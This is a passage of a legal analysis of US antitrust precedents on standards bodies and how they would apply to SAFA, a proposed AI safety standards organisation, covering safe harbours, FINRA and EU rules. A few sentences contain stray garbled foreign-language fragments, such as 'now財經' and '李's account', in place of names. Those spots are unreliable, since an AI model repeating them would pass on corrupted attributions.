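In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a gas burner maker challenged an alleged refusal to supply gas for its product. The trial judge dismissed the case. The court of appeals agreed, finding no harm to the public because the complaint did not show that total sales of gas burners had fallen noticeably or that buyers had missed out on a superior product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. Nobody will buy a burner they cannot get gas for, so the alleged refusal kept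 the product off the market whatever its merits. The Court treated such a refusal as illegal per se, so Radiant Burners did not have to prove wider harm to the public. It was also no defence that the company was too small for its destruction to matter to the economy.

The justices were deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so they took the allegations as true. They did not find that the tests were biased, and they awarded no damages. Their reasoning depends mainly on the refusal to supply gas and little on the quality of the tests. The case therefore doesn't establish that a poorly designed test is illegal per se. Nor does it stop a utility from deciding on its own not to supply gas to a burner it considers dangerous, since Section 1 requires an agreement.

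### When exclusion is illegal per se

Twenty-four years after *Radiant Burners*, the Supreme Court made clear that not every joint refusal to deal is automatically illegal. The case involved Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. It charged members and nonmembers the same prices but shared its profits among members as a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Pacific believed they were punishing it for running its own wholesale business. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

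*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled Pacific. The court of appeals held that the expulsion was a per se illegal boycott because Pacific had received no procedural protection. All seven justices who took part in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision disagreed. In the boycotts that the Court had previously condemned per se, the boycotters had often cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed to compete. They frequently dominated their market, and they usually had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott need not have all of these features to be illegal per se. But expulsion from a buying cooperative is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition.

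Pacific had shown neither. It could still buy from the cooperative, and the only loss in the record was its rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year as a member. The justices sent the case back for review under the rule of reason, again without awarding damages.

The Court did not overrule *Radiant Burners*, but cited it as an example of a per se boycott, describing it as the denial of a necessary certification. A seal that buyers hardly notice is not necessary, so withholding it should fall under the rule of reason. If buyers come to insist on the seal, a joint refusal to grant it looks more like the refusal to supply gas in *Radiant Burners*. The legal risk therefore grows as the standard succeeds, and a body that was harmless at first may need better safeguards within a few years.

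In *Northwest*, the Court also recognized no general right to be heard. It reasoned that no amount of procedure can save an agreement that is illegal per se, and that a lack of procedure cannot make a lawful agreement illegal, because antitrust law does not require joint ventures to give anyone a hearing. This is consistent with the demand for safeguards in *Allied Tube* three years later, because *Northwest* concerned whether missing procedures trigger the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, fair procedures can still help show that a standard reflects expert judgment and not the members' commercial interests.

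### Can buyers ignore the certificate?

*Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1988 decision by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, is the most helpful precedent for bodies that test and certify. Consolidated made sucker rods, the steel rods that connect the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery at the surface. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote specifications for such equipment and licensed manufacturers to put its monogram on products that met them. The institute withheld the monogram from Consolidated's rod, and Consolidated sued.

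The Fifth Circuit ruled for the institute. It held that a trade association does not automatically violate Section 1 by publishing an unfavourable opinion of a manufacturer's product, if it does not constrain anyone to follow that opinion. Oil producers could buy rods without the monogram, and the institute had not made them promise not to. Consolidated may well have lost sales because buyers trusted the institute, but those buyers were still making their own choice. A homeowner, by contrast, cannot use a gas burner if the utility refuses to supply gas for it. This difference gives plaintiffs a reason to allege an agreement to boycott whatever does not meet a standard, as the testing company NSS Labs did in its suit against the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and others.

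*Consolidated Metal* protects an association against the claim that its opinion was itself a boycott, but it offers less protection when someone has manipulated that opinion. The boiler and electrical codes in the next two cases were also voluntary until a government adopted them, and in both cases the manipulation did lasting damage to a competitor.

### One letter about boilers

If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by shutting off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, entered in the mid-1960s with a different design. Its probe had a short time delay so that surging and bubbling water would not keep triggering the cutoff needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

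The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the relevant safety code. At the time, the nonprofit had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. Its codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one on boilers. Volunteers from industry did much of the work. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the section on heating boilers. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurer whose controlling owner bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

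The U.S. Supreme Court, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), described what they did next:

1. James, Hardin and others from McDonnell & Miller met to plan a response to Hydrolevel. The two men helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code, worded to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it.
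2. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and forwarded the letter to Hardin. He wrote the reply to a question he had helped to write, and treated it as an "unofficial communication" so that he did not have to show it to the full subcommittee.
3. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. It warned that with a time delay there could be no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level.
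4. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

The reply was also bad engineering, because a cutoff placed high enough in the boiler could wait a moment and still stop the fuel before the water became dangerously low. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in June 1972 that its code did not forbid time delays, and added a warning paragraph that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME investigated two years later and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly, because it never discovered James's part in the original letter. James revealed it when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Before the trial, Hydrolevel kept the lawsuit but sold all its other assets for salvage value.

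ASME argued that it should not have to pay for a scheme it had never approved or benefited from. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway because James and Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to be speaking for the society. The majority thought that making ASME liable only for what it approved would give it a reason not to check what people did in its name, and that only the society itself could take systematic precautions against such abuse. ASME had begun publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes, with its replies, so that engineers could spot mistakes.

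Three justices dissented. Justice Lewis Powell noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent reply had exposed the whole organisation to damages it might not survive. This is a serious objection, because the trial court had entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against a society with an annual budget of just over $12 million. An appeals court found the award excessive and ordered a new calculation, and ASME settled for $4.75 million. McDonnell & Miller and the insurer, whose executives had devised the scheme, had settled earlier for a combined $800,000. The case gave volunteer bodies good reason to monitor their committees.

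The justices expressly did not rule on honest code interpretations that health or safety considerations reasonably support, so the ruling does not expose a standards body to damages for every unpopular interpretation.

### A packed meeting

*Allied Tube*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1988, concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980, when almost all conduit sold in the United States was steel, a manufacturer called Indian Head began selling a plastic version that it considered cheaper to install, more flexible and less prone to short circuits. The plastic conduit needed approval in the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and revises every three years. The association had more than 31,500 members, including insurers, firefighters, academics and manufacturers. Many state and local governments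 adopted the code into law with little or no change, private laboratories normally would not certify electrical products that did not meet it, and many insurers would not cover buildings that did not comply.

One of the association's expert panels approved the plastic conduit, but the proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits, few of whom had the documents needed to follow the discussion. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

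Indian Head sued under Section 1. Allied admitted that it had conspired with the others to exclude plastic conduit and had a financial interest in doing so. Applying the rule of reason, the jury found that the steel group had harmed competition and subverted the association's process, although it had broken none of the association's rules. The jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That concern had some scientific basis, since the plastic might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the belief did not excuse the scheme. The Court had similarly refused in *Professional Engineers* (1978) to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety.

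The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled to $11.4 million. The award covered only profits that Indian Head lost because exclusion from the code hurt its reputation in the market, not losses from governments adopting the code. The trial judge threw out the verdict, ruling that Allied was immune. The U.S. Court of Appeals, in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, ordered him to reinstate the award, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. These approvals suggest that the vote had delayed a useful product, though they don't prove that the fears of 1980 were unfounded.

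The Supreme Court decided only that Allied had no immunity. It had also agreed to consider whether packing the meeting violated the Sherman Act, but later dropped that question. The finding that the steel group's conduct was unreasonable therefore comes from the jury, and the Court never wrote general rules of liability for standards bodies.

Because of Allied's admission, Indian Head also didn't have to prove an agreement, which is often the hardest part of such a case. Golden Bridge Technology failed to prove one in *Golden Bridge Technology v. Motorola*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2008. The company owned patents on an optional feature of the standard for third-generation mobile phones. When the standards body removed the feature, Golden Bridge accused several of the body's members of conspiring against the company. The court ruled for the defendants because the evidence was also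 consistent with each of them deciding independently that the feature should be removed. Members of a standards body have to talk to one another constantly to write a standard, so contacts before a decision are weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The two cases differ somewhat on how easily a plaintiff can prove an agreement. In *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court cited Areeda for the view that courts routinely treat standards associations as continuing conspiracies of their members, which would make an agreement easy to prove. The court in *Golden Bridge* required evidence of a specific agreement to exclude the plaintiff. This may be partly because the plaintiffs challenged different things. A company that challenges a standard itself can point to the members' shared decision to adopt it, but one that alleges a secret plot behind the decision needs evidence of the plot.

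### Why lobbying is protected but packing a vote may not be

Allied's defence relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people who jointly ask the government for action, even when they want it to hurt their competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the railroads were immune from antitrust liability even if their sole purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors and their methods were deceptive. It reasoned that the Sherman Act governs business, not politics, and that citizens have a right to petition their government. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to requests made to the executive branch. The doctrine does not protect a sham, in which a company does not actually want the government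 action it requests.

The Supreme Court explained in *Allied Tube* that the immunity can apply in two ways. If a valid government decision restrains trade, those who urged it are fully immune. If private conduct restrains trade directly, those responsible are immune only when the harm is incidental to a valid effort to influence the government. An example of incidental harm is a truck company losing customers because of a railroad's political advertising.

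Allied argued that the fire association was practically a legislature. It said state and local governments lacked the expertise to second-guess the electrical code, so the best way to influence the law was to influence the association. The Court accepted much of this argument, agreeing that Allied had genuinely wanted to influence governments and that most of the harm to competition came from the code's adoption into law. It described the case as a close one.

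The Court nevertheless rejected Allied's defence, because no government had given the association official authority and many of its voters stood to gain from restraining competition. It reasoned that if every sincere attempt to influence government earned immunity, competitors could fix a price and claim they were merely proposing it to a regulator. Packing the meeting may have been the most effective way to change the law, but the Court did not accept this as grounds for immunity, since the most effective method might sometimes be bribery.

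Most importantly, Allied had organised the vote that made the decision, rather than only trying to persuade the people voting. The Court called this "commercial activity with a political impact" and judged it by the ordinary antitrust rules. Allied could have argued its scientific case before the association, paid for advertisements, or lobbied every state legislature together with the other steel companies, but it was not immune when it filled the decision-making body with people who shared its financial interest.

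Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the ruling would damage a useful system. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the electrical code word for word, and 19 more had made only minor changes. More than 400 private organisations were writing similar codes. White wrote that the people who understand a product best are mostly those who make and sell it, and that they would now hesitate to criticise a rival's dangerous product for fear of a lawsuit. The majority replied that its holding covered only an economically interested party that exercised decision-making authority, and that participants remained free to argue from accurate evidence.

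White's worry is partly justified. A manufacturer that votes honestly against a hazardous product loses its immunity just as Allied did, and must defend its vote under the rule of reason. But it can still win the case, and an honest vote after a fair hearing is much easier to defend than one cast by 230 recruits who were given instructions by walkie-talkie. White's alternative would also have left Indian Head without a remedy for a vote that the steel companies had, in effect, bought.

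In the later case *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.*, Sessions repaired leaking underground tanks by lining them. Joor, a tank manufacturer, persuaded a private association of fire chiefs to amend its influential fire code in a way that hurt the lining business. The U.S. Court of Appeals at first treated Joor as immune, but sent the case back to the trial court after *Allied Tube*. In 1994 it again ruled for Joor, because Sessions had lost its business when local officials enforced the code as law, not because the code itself had influenced customers.

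The Noerr-Pennington doctrine therefore helps most when governments adopt a private standard and the plaintiff's losses come from that adoption. A purely private standard affects the market only through the decisions of companies and their customers, so the competitors who write and apply it can expect little protection from the doctrine. They can still jointly ask Congress to make the standard law.

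### What courts look for in a standards body

The opinions contain no official checklist, but the same facts keep deciding the cases. A court would probably ask about the following, and no single answer settles every case:

- Who votes? Industry expertise is welcome, but votes held by companies that profit from excluding a product invite suspicion. Even Allied's lawyer conceded that there would be no immunity if the association's rules had given steel makers a veto. Independent voters help only if they have the information and power to disagree.
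- Are the criteria objective? A published test that outsiders can repeat makes favouritism easier to detect. Vague criteria leave room for the arbitrary decisions that Radiant Burners alleged, and an unpublished interpretation let Hardin condemn a product by letter.
- Is compliance voluntary? A court is likely to look past the label and ask whether a company can realistically sell without approval. *Consolidated Metal* favours a body whose opinion buyers can ignore, while *Northwest* makes exclusion more dangerous when a rival cannot compete without what the group controls.
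- Can a rival appeal to someone independent? Antitrust law doesn't require a hearing, but a good one is evidence of fairness. Indian Head did appeal to the association's board, which refused to help because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them. An appeal that checks only whether members followed the rules is worth little if the rules themselves allow abuse. It also has to be quick: more than 13 months passed between ASME's letter against time delays and its partial correction.
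- Have members agree to shun what fails? This is the most dangerous fact for a defendant, because it can move a case from the rule of reason to the per se rule. A customer that reads a test report and decides not to buy is in a much safer position than a group of companies that promise one another not to.

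## Which laws protect standards bodies, and would SAFA qualify?

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of writing standards through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which it extended to standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. SAFA could probably qualify for protection if it gave outsiders a real share in its decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain much less, because Congress did not extend a standards organisation's protection to the companies that take part in it.

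### What the two Acts offer

Congress passed the first version of the 1993 Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The 2004 change came two decades after the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a misleading letter about a boiler part. According to the US Department of Justice's court filing *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), a House report on the 2004 bill called that case and *Allied Tube* "particularly instructive". Congress worried that nonprofit standards bodies, which rely on volunteers and have little money for lawsuits, would cut back their work.

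Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a body that qualifies gets three kinds of protection:

- Courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. They cannot treat the work as illegal per se, whether the plaintiff sues under federal law or a similar state law.
- A winning plaintiff recovers its actual loss, with interest and legal fees, instead of three times the loss. This limit applies only if the body has notified the government of its work.
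- If the body wins, it can recover its own legal fees when the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. In most antitrust cases only a winning plaintiff can recover fees.

None of this exempts the body from antitrust law. It can still lose under the rule of reason, and a court can still order it to change a standard. But guaranteed rule-of-reason review is valuable, because plaintiffs seldom win under that rule and the Justice Department prosecutes almost only per se offences. Courts must also consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", which seems to leave little room for a quick-look analysis.

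The rule of reason and the fee rules apply automatically, according to the US Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. To limit damages, a standards body must file a notice with the department and the FTC within 90 days of starting its standards work. The notice gives the body's name and main place of business and includes documents showing what the work covers. Under the U.S. Code, the agencies then have 30 days to announce the filing in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or at the end of the 30 days if the agencies are late.

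If SAFA began drafting its first standard on 5 January 2027, it would have until 5 April to file its notice. Filing sooner would be safer, because a rival that sued before the notice took effect could still claim treble damages. SAFA would have to file again if it took on new kinds of standards work.

The agencies do not have to decide whether the filer meets the legal definition of a standards body. Neither side in a lawsuit can use the agencies' response to support or answer an antitrust claim. SAFA could therefore file on time and still have to prove in court that it qualified.

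### Why the companies get less

The statutory definition of a standards development organisation excludes "the parties participating" in it. A separate clause keeps a company liable for treble damages if it took part in unlawful standards work and its business was likely to benefit directly. That description fits SAFA's founders, who sell the models the standards would cover, but not its full-time staff or an academic volunteer with nothing to sell.

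The 2004 Act also left unchanged how courts treat the participating companies. Most courts already apply the rule of reason when competitors agree on a product standard, but the Act would guarantee that treatment only for SAFA, not for its founders. Congress stated in its findings that standards bodies do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations that occur while they develop standards, which helps explain why it gave them more protection than their members. That reasoning is less convincing for a body that three market leaders created.

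This example uses invented figures. A small developer proves that an unlawful SAFA standard cost it $40 million. The loss occurred three years before the judgment, simple interest is 4 per cent a year, and the developer's legal fees are $5 million. The example assumes no interest on treble damages, since courts seldom add it for the period before judgment.

| | SAFA, without a notice | SAFA, with a notice in effect | A founder that took part |
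|---|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Damages | $120 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| Interest | None | $4.8 million | None |
| Legal fees | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $125 million | $49.8 million | $125 million |

The notice would save SAFA $75.2 million. But the developer could instead pursue one of the founders for the full $125 million, which Google could easily pay, so filing a notice would mainly protect SAFA from bankruptcy.

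The companies might have slightly more protection on legal fees. Under the U.S. Code, they lose the special fee rules only when a court has found a violation, so a founder that defeated a frivolous suit might be able to recover its costs.

### Joint research, and conduct outside the Acts

The founders could get all three protections for themselves by forming a joint venture for research. The 1993 Act covers companies that work together to run experiments, develop or test basic engineering techniques, or exchange research information. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify. One candidate would be a joint project to measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. The companies would have to notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and to report any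 later changes in membership.

That protection does not cover agreements that limit the production, marketing or provision of a member's own products, or most agreements that stop a member from doing other research. It also does not cover dividing up markets, or exchanging information about prices, costs, sales or production that the venture does not reasonably need. The founders could develop the biological test together under the Act, but the Act would not cover a promise not to release any model that failed the test. The promise would not automatically be illegal, but the ordinary antitrust rules would apply. Felstead has proposed that Congress amend the Act to permit some output restrictions for safety.

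The list of excluded conduct is shorter for standards bodies. It covers dividing up markets, setting or restraining prices, and exchanging commercial information, such as prices and costs, that the standards work does not reasonably require. SAFA could probably collect what testers charge in order to estimate the cost of a proposed audit, but it would have much more trouble justifying the exchange of subscription prices among its members.

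This shorter list does not include output restrictions, so SAFA could argue that the Act guarantees it the rule of reason even for a standard that delays some releases. The argument may work for a technical test that a model must pass. It is much weaker for a timetable for when developers may train their next model, because a timetable may not count as a standard under the Act. Even if SAFA won, the Act would still not protect the companies that agreed to the delay.

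### NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike

To qualify under the 2004 Act, an organisation must develop "voluntary consensus standards" through procedures that provide openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The definition refers to a 1998 circular from the White House budget office, but the circular defined only consensus. Courts have had little opportunity to explain the other requirements. The best-known dispute about them, which involved antivirus software, ended without settling what they mean.

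NSS Labs tested security products and sold reports comparing them. It belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), where companies selling security software greatly outnumbered testers. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a standard that required testers to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs objected that vendors could then tailor their products to the test.

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under Section 1 and California's antitrust law. It alleged that vendors had met at a conference in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow the planned standard. Its best evidence was an email a year later in which a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that Symantec would not deal with such testers. NSS Labs also complained about software licences that barred customers from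 letting anyone use their copies for comparative tests.

CrowdStrike left the case early when NSS Labs dropped its claims against the company. The two also settled a dispute over NSS Labs' poor test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. NSS Labs retracted the results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised, according to TechTarget.

AMTSO argued that the 2004 Act ruled out the per se claims against it. The Justice Department disagreed in June 2019 and urged the judge not to assume that AMTSO qualified. The department wanted AMTSO to bear the burden of proof, because an organisation knows its own procedures best and courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It knew of no earlier decision on who carried that burden.

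The department concentrated on balance. If a body requires 70 per cent of votes to adopt a standard and vendors hold 80 per cent, the vendors can pass whatever they like, and the apparent consensus shows only that they agree with one another. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, a law firm's note, pointed out that vendors also outnumbered testers in the market, so AMTSO could reply that its membership reflected the industry. But Congress wanted to prevent domination by any "single group of interested persons", and such a membership can still let the largest group dominate.

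Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the whole complaint on 13 August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, she found several gaps:

- The complaint did not link ESET to the alleged boycott. ESET had even voted against the standard.
- AMTSO itself had only adopted a voluntary standard by what looked like a legitimate vote.
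- The per se rule did not apply, because the standard gave a plausible reason for sharing test plans: communication with vendors could make testing fairer and more transparent.
- NSS Labs had not properly defined the relevant markets or shown that the defendants had power in them. It was unclear whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 per cent or 100 per cent of its potential customers among vendors.

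Freeman did not decide whether AMTSO qualified under the 2004 Act. She thought there might be factual disputes on that question, and noted that the standard did not prescribe a testing method but dealt mainly with what testers and vendors had to tell each other. Symantec and ESET had asked her to extend the Act to them as AMTSO members, and she did not decide that either.

NSS Labs filed an amended complaint later that month, and the remaining defendants again asked the judge to dismiss it. Before she could rule, NSS Labs (2019) announced on 3 December that it was withdrawing the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. AMTSO then sought its legal fees under a California law against suits meant to silence people. Freeman denied the fees in April 2020 because AMTSO had originally invoked that law only in case its motion to dismiss failed (US District Court for the Northern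 District of California, *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc*, 2020).

The ruling should reassure SAFA's founders that a voluntary standard with a sensible technical purpose may escape the per se rule even without the 2004 Act. But SAFA could provoke a similar dispute, because it would set qualifications for the auditors who examine its founders' models, just as AMTSO's vendors set rules for the companies that tested their products. If the founders agreed to hire only SAFA-approved auditors, a rejected auditor could bring much the same claim as NSS Labs, perhaps with better evidence of market power.

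### Would SAFA meet the definition?

So little is public about SAFA's procedures that nobody can yet say whether it would qualify.

| Requirement | What it involves | What is known about SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Affected parties receive notice and can take part | Membership rules are undecided |
| Balance of interests | No single group dominates decisions | The three founders all develop frontier models. Hassabis suggested a board with an independent majority |
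| Due process | Participants can see drafts, state objections and have them considered | No published procedure |
| Appeals | A party can challenge an adverse decision | No published procedure |
| Consensus | Participants reach substantial agreement after considering objections | No published voting rules |

SAFA could meet most of these requirements by copying established bodies. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) observed in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that most technical standards organisations already have policies on openness, balance, consensus and appeals. The founders would give up little by setting up an appeals panel, but balance would require them to let others outvote them.

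The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has traditionally allowed no single interest group more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Under that limit, model developers together could hold at most five seats on a 15-member SAFA committee, leaving ten for customers, outside testers, academics and others. The 2004 Act does not require this ratio, but a body that followed it would have a good answer to the objection that the Justice Department raised against AMTSO.

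An independent board would help less if staff from the three founders wrote the standards and the board only approved them. Those employees could advise on testing without holding most of the votes.

In June 2025, the Justice Department and the patent office warned in a patent case against Samsung that competition concerns were particularly acute when large companies with market power controlled a standards body, according to MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025). The case concerned companies that use patented technology, so the warning does not apply directly to SAFA, but it suggests that officials would look closely at a body run by three market leaders.

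SAFA's standards must also be voluntary, and now財經 describes them as voluntary. But The Straits Times reported that the companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, whose rules bind its members. The more closely SAFA followed that model, the less it would resemble the organisations Congress had in mind in 2004.

Even if SAFA qualified, the Act would cover only its work on standards, which includes writing them, interpreting them and using them to assess whether a product complies. SAFA could therefore probably test models against its own standards under the Act. Coverage is less certain for incident-reporting rules, since they mainly govern what developers disclose, and Freeman had doubts about a standard that mainly governed exchanges of information. Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, was more favorable in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance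 Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He argued that the principles behind the Acts fit AI safety well, including common testing methods and categories for reporting incidents, as long as companies do not use safety as a pretext for excluding rivals. However, he was recommending a policy to the agencies, and a court would have to apply Congress's definition.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

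The founders could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on SAFA. Under the department's business review procedure, a company or association describes its plan in writing and provides the relevant documents. The Antitrust Division, which may ask for more information, then either states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan or declines to give a view. It reviews only proposed conduct, so the founders would have to ask before they put their plan into effect. They have little time left, since the launch is planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027.

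A favourable letter states only the department's intentions on the day it was written, and the department remains free to sue later. According to its rule, the department has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared when the applicant had disclosed everything truthfully. The letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the courts, so subscribers who believed that SAFA had raised their bills could still sue.

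The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the technical standards behind Wi-Fi, obtained such a letter in February 2015. It wanted to limit when companies using patents essential to its standards could face court orders sought by the patents' owners, and to clarify what counted as a reasonable royalty. The department replied that it had no present intention to challenge the new policy. In September 2020, under different leadership, the department sent a second letter, saying that people had wrongly treated the first as an endorsement and warning that the policy might discourage innovation. The next administration reclassified the second letter as a comment. The department never sued IEEE over the policy, but it changed its position twice in about six years with little change in the law.

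A letter could still be worth having because it would make a government lawsuit less likely, and the founders would have to settle their voting rules and appeals process, which they have not yet published, before requesting it. Companies have few other ways to learn what officials think, since the agencies have withdrawn earlier guidance on standard-setting without replacing it, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* noted. Felstead considered the procedure more onerous than general guidance but suggested the department could encourage AI labs to use it.

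李's account of the founders' plans does not mention a request for a review letter. The omission is weak evidence that they have not requested one, because the department normally publishes a request only when it responds. Requesting a letter would be consistent with Lehane's view that the companies need no waiver, since a review letter does not permit anyone to break the law.

### The European Union's approach

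SAFA's founders also sell their models in Europe, where the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on standards. A standardisation agreement normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that misses a condition is not automatically unlawful, but the Commission then examines its likely effects. The Commission is much stricter when companies use a standard as part of a wider plan to exclude rivals. The conditions resemble those of the 2004 Act, but companies can rely on the European safe harbour, whereas the American one covers only the standards body. The guidelines do not bind courts. Because SAFA's membership rules are unsettled, its position in Europe is as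 uncertain as in the United States.

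## Do FINRA, airline safety and cybersecurity show that no waiver is needed?

The three examples support going without a waiver only for sharing technical information about dangers. Airlines pool safety data, and companies in many industries warn one another about hackers, without seeking a new antitrust waiver each time. SAFA could do the same when it collects reports of safety incidents. But the competitors in these two examples do not jointly decide which products are safe enough to sell or who may inspect them. FINRA makes similar decisions about brokers, but it acts under a federal statute and the supervision of a federal agency, and SAFA would have neither.

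Lehane cited airlines as a precedent, and Yildirim mentioned another, the Obama administration's guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Stan, the labs themselves modelled SAFA on FINRA.

### Why FINRA can regulate its own industry

FINRA can inspect brokers and fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels normally has to close. If the largest brokers had set up such a body on their own, an expelled rival could have sued them over a group boycott.

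FINRA's legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress added "registered securities associations" to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may register an association only if it finds that the association can carry out the statute's purposes and enforce the rules against its members. The association's rules also may not burden competition more than those purposes require.

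The SEC continues to supervise FINRA after registering it. FINRA must file every proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most changes take effect only if the SEC approves them. Some, such as changes to fees, can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said of the similar arrangement for stock exchanges that "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

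The Securities Exchange Act contains no express exemption from antitrust law. Courts have inferred one in some cases, reasoning that Congress could not have wanted an antitrust judge to forbid conduct it had authorised the SEC to permit. The extent of this protection depends on how closely the SEC supervises the conduct.

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange for quick price quotations. The Exchange temporarily approved the lines in 1958. In February 1959 it ordered its members to remove them, without warning Silver, and then repeatedly refused to tell him why. He said that his business dropped sharply and that one of his two firms soon stopped operating.

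In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Exchange had violated Section 1. Without the securities laws, its order would have been a group boycott and illegal per se. Although the Exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, including their dealings with outsiders, the Court would infer an exception to antitrust law only where the Securities Exchange Act needed one to work, and then "only to the minimum extent necessary".

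At the time, the SEC could order changes to the Exchange's rules but could not review how the Exchange applied them to a particular firm. An antitrust court was therefore the only check on unfair treatment, and cutting Silver off without a reason or a hearing served no purpose of the securities laws. The justices noted that the SEC already reviewed disciplinary decisions by FINRA's predecessor, and they left open whether such review would have changed the result. They also found that the members had acted by agreement against Silver, even though they had promised to obey the Exchange long before the dispute. SAFA's members could expect the same ruling if they promised in advance to follow its decisions.

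The investment banks in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) fared better. Sixty investors sued ten banks that had sold newly issued shares in several hundred technology companies between 1997 and 2000. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to buyers who accepted harmful conditions, such as buying more of the same shares later at rising prices. The banks argued that the securities laws left no room for the suit, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It considered four factors:

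1. whether a regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct
2. whether the regulator actually uses that authority
3. whether applying both sets of laws could produce conflicting requirements
4. whether the conduct lies at the centre of what the regulatory law covers

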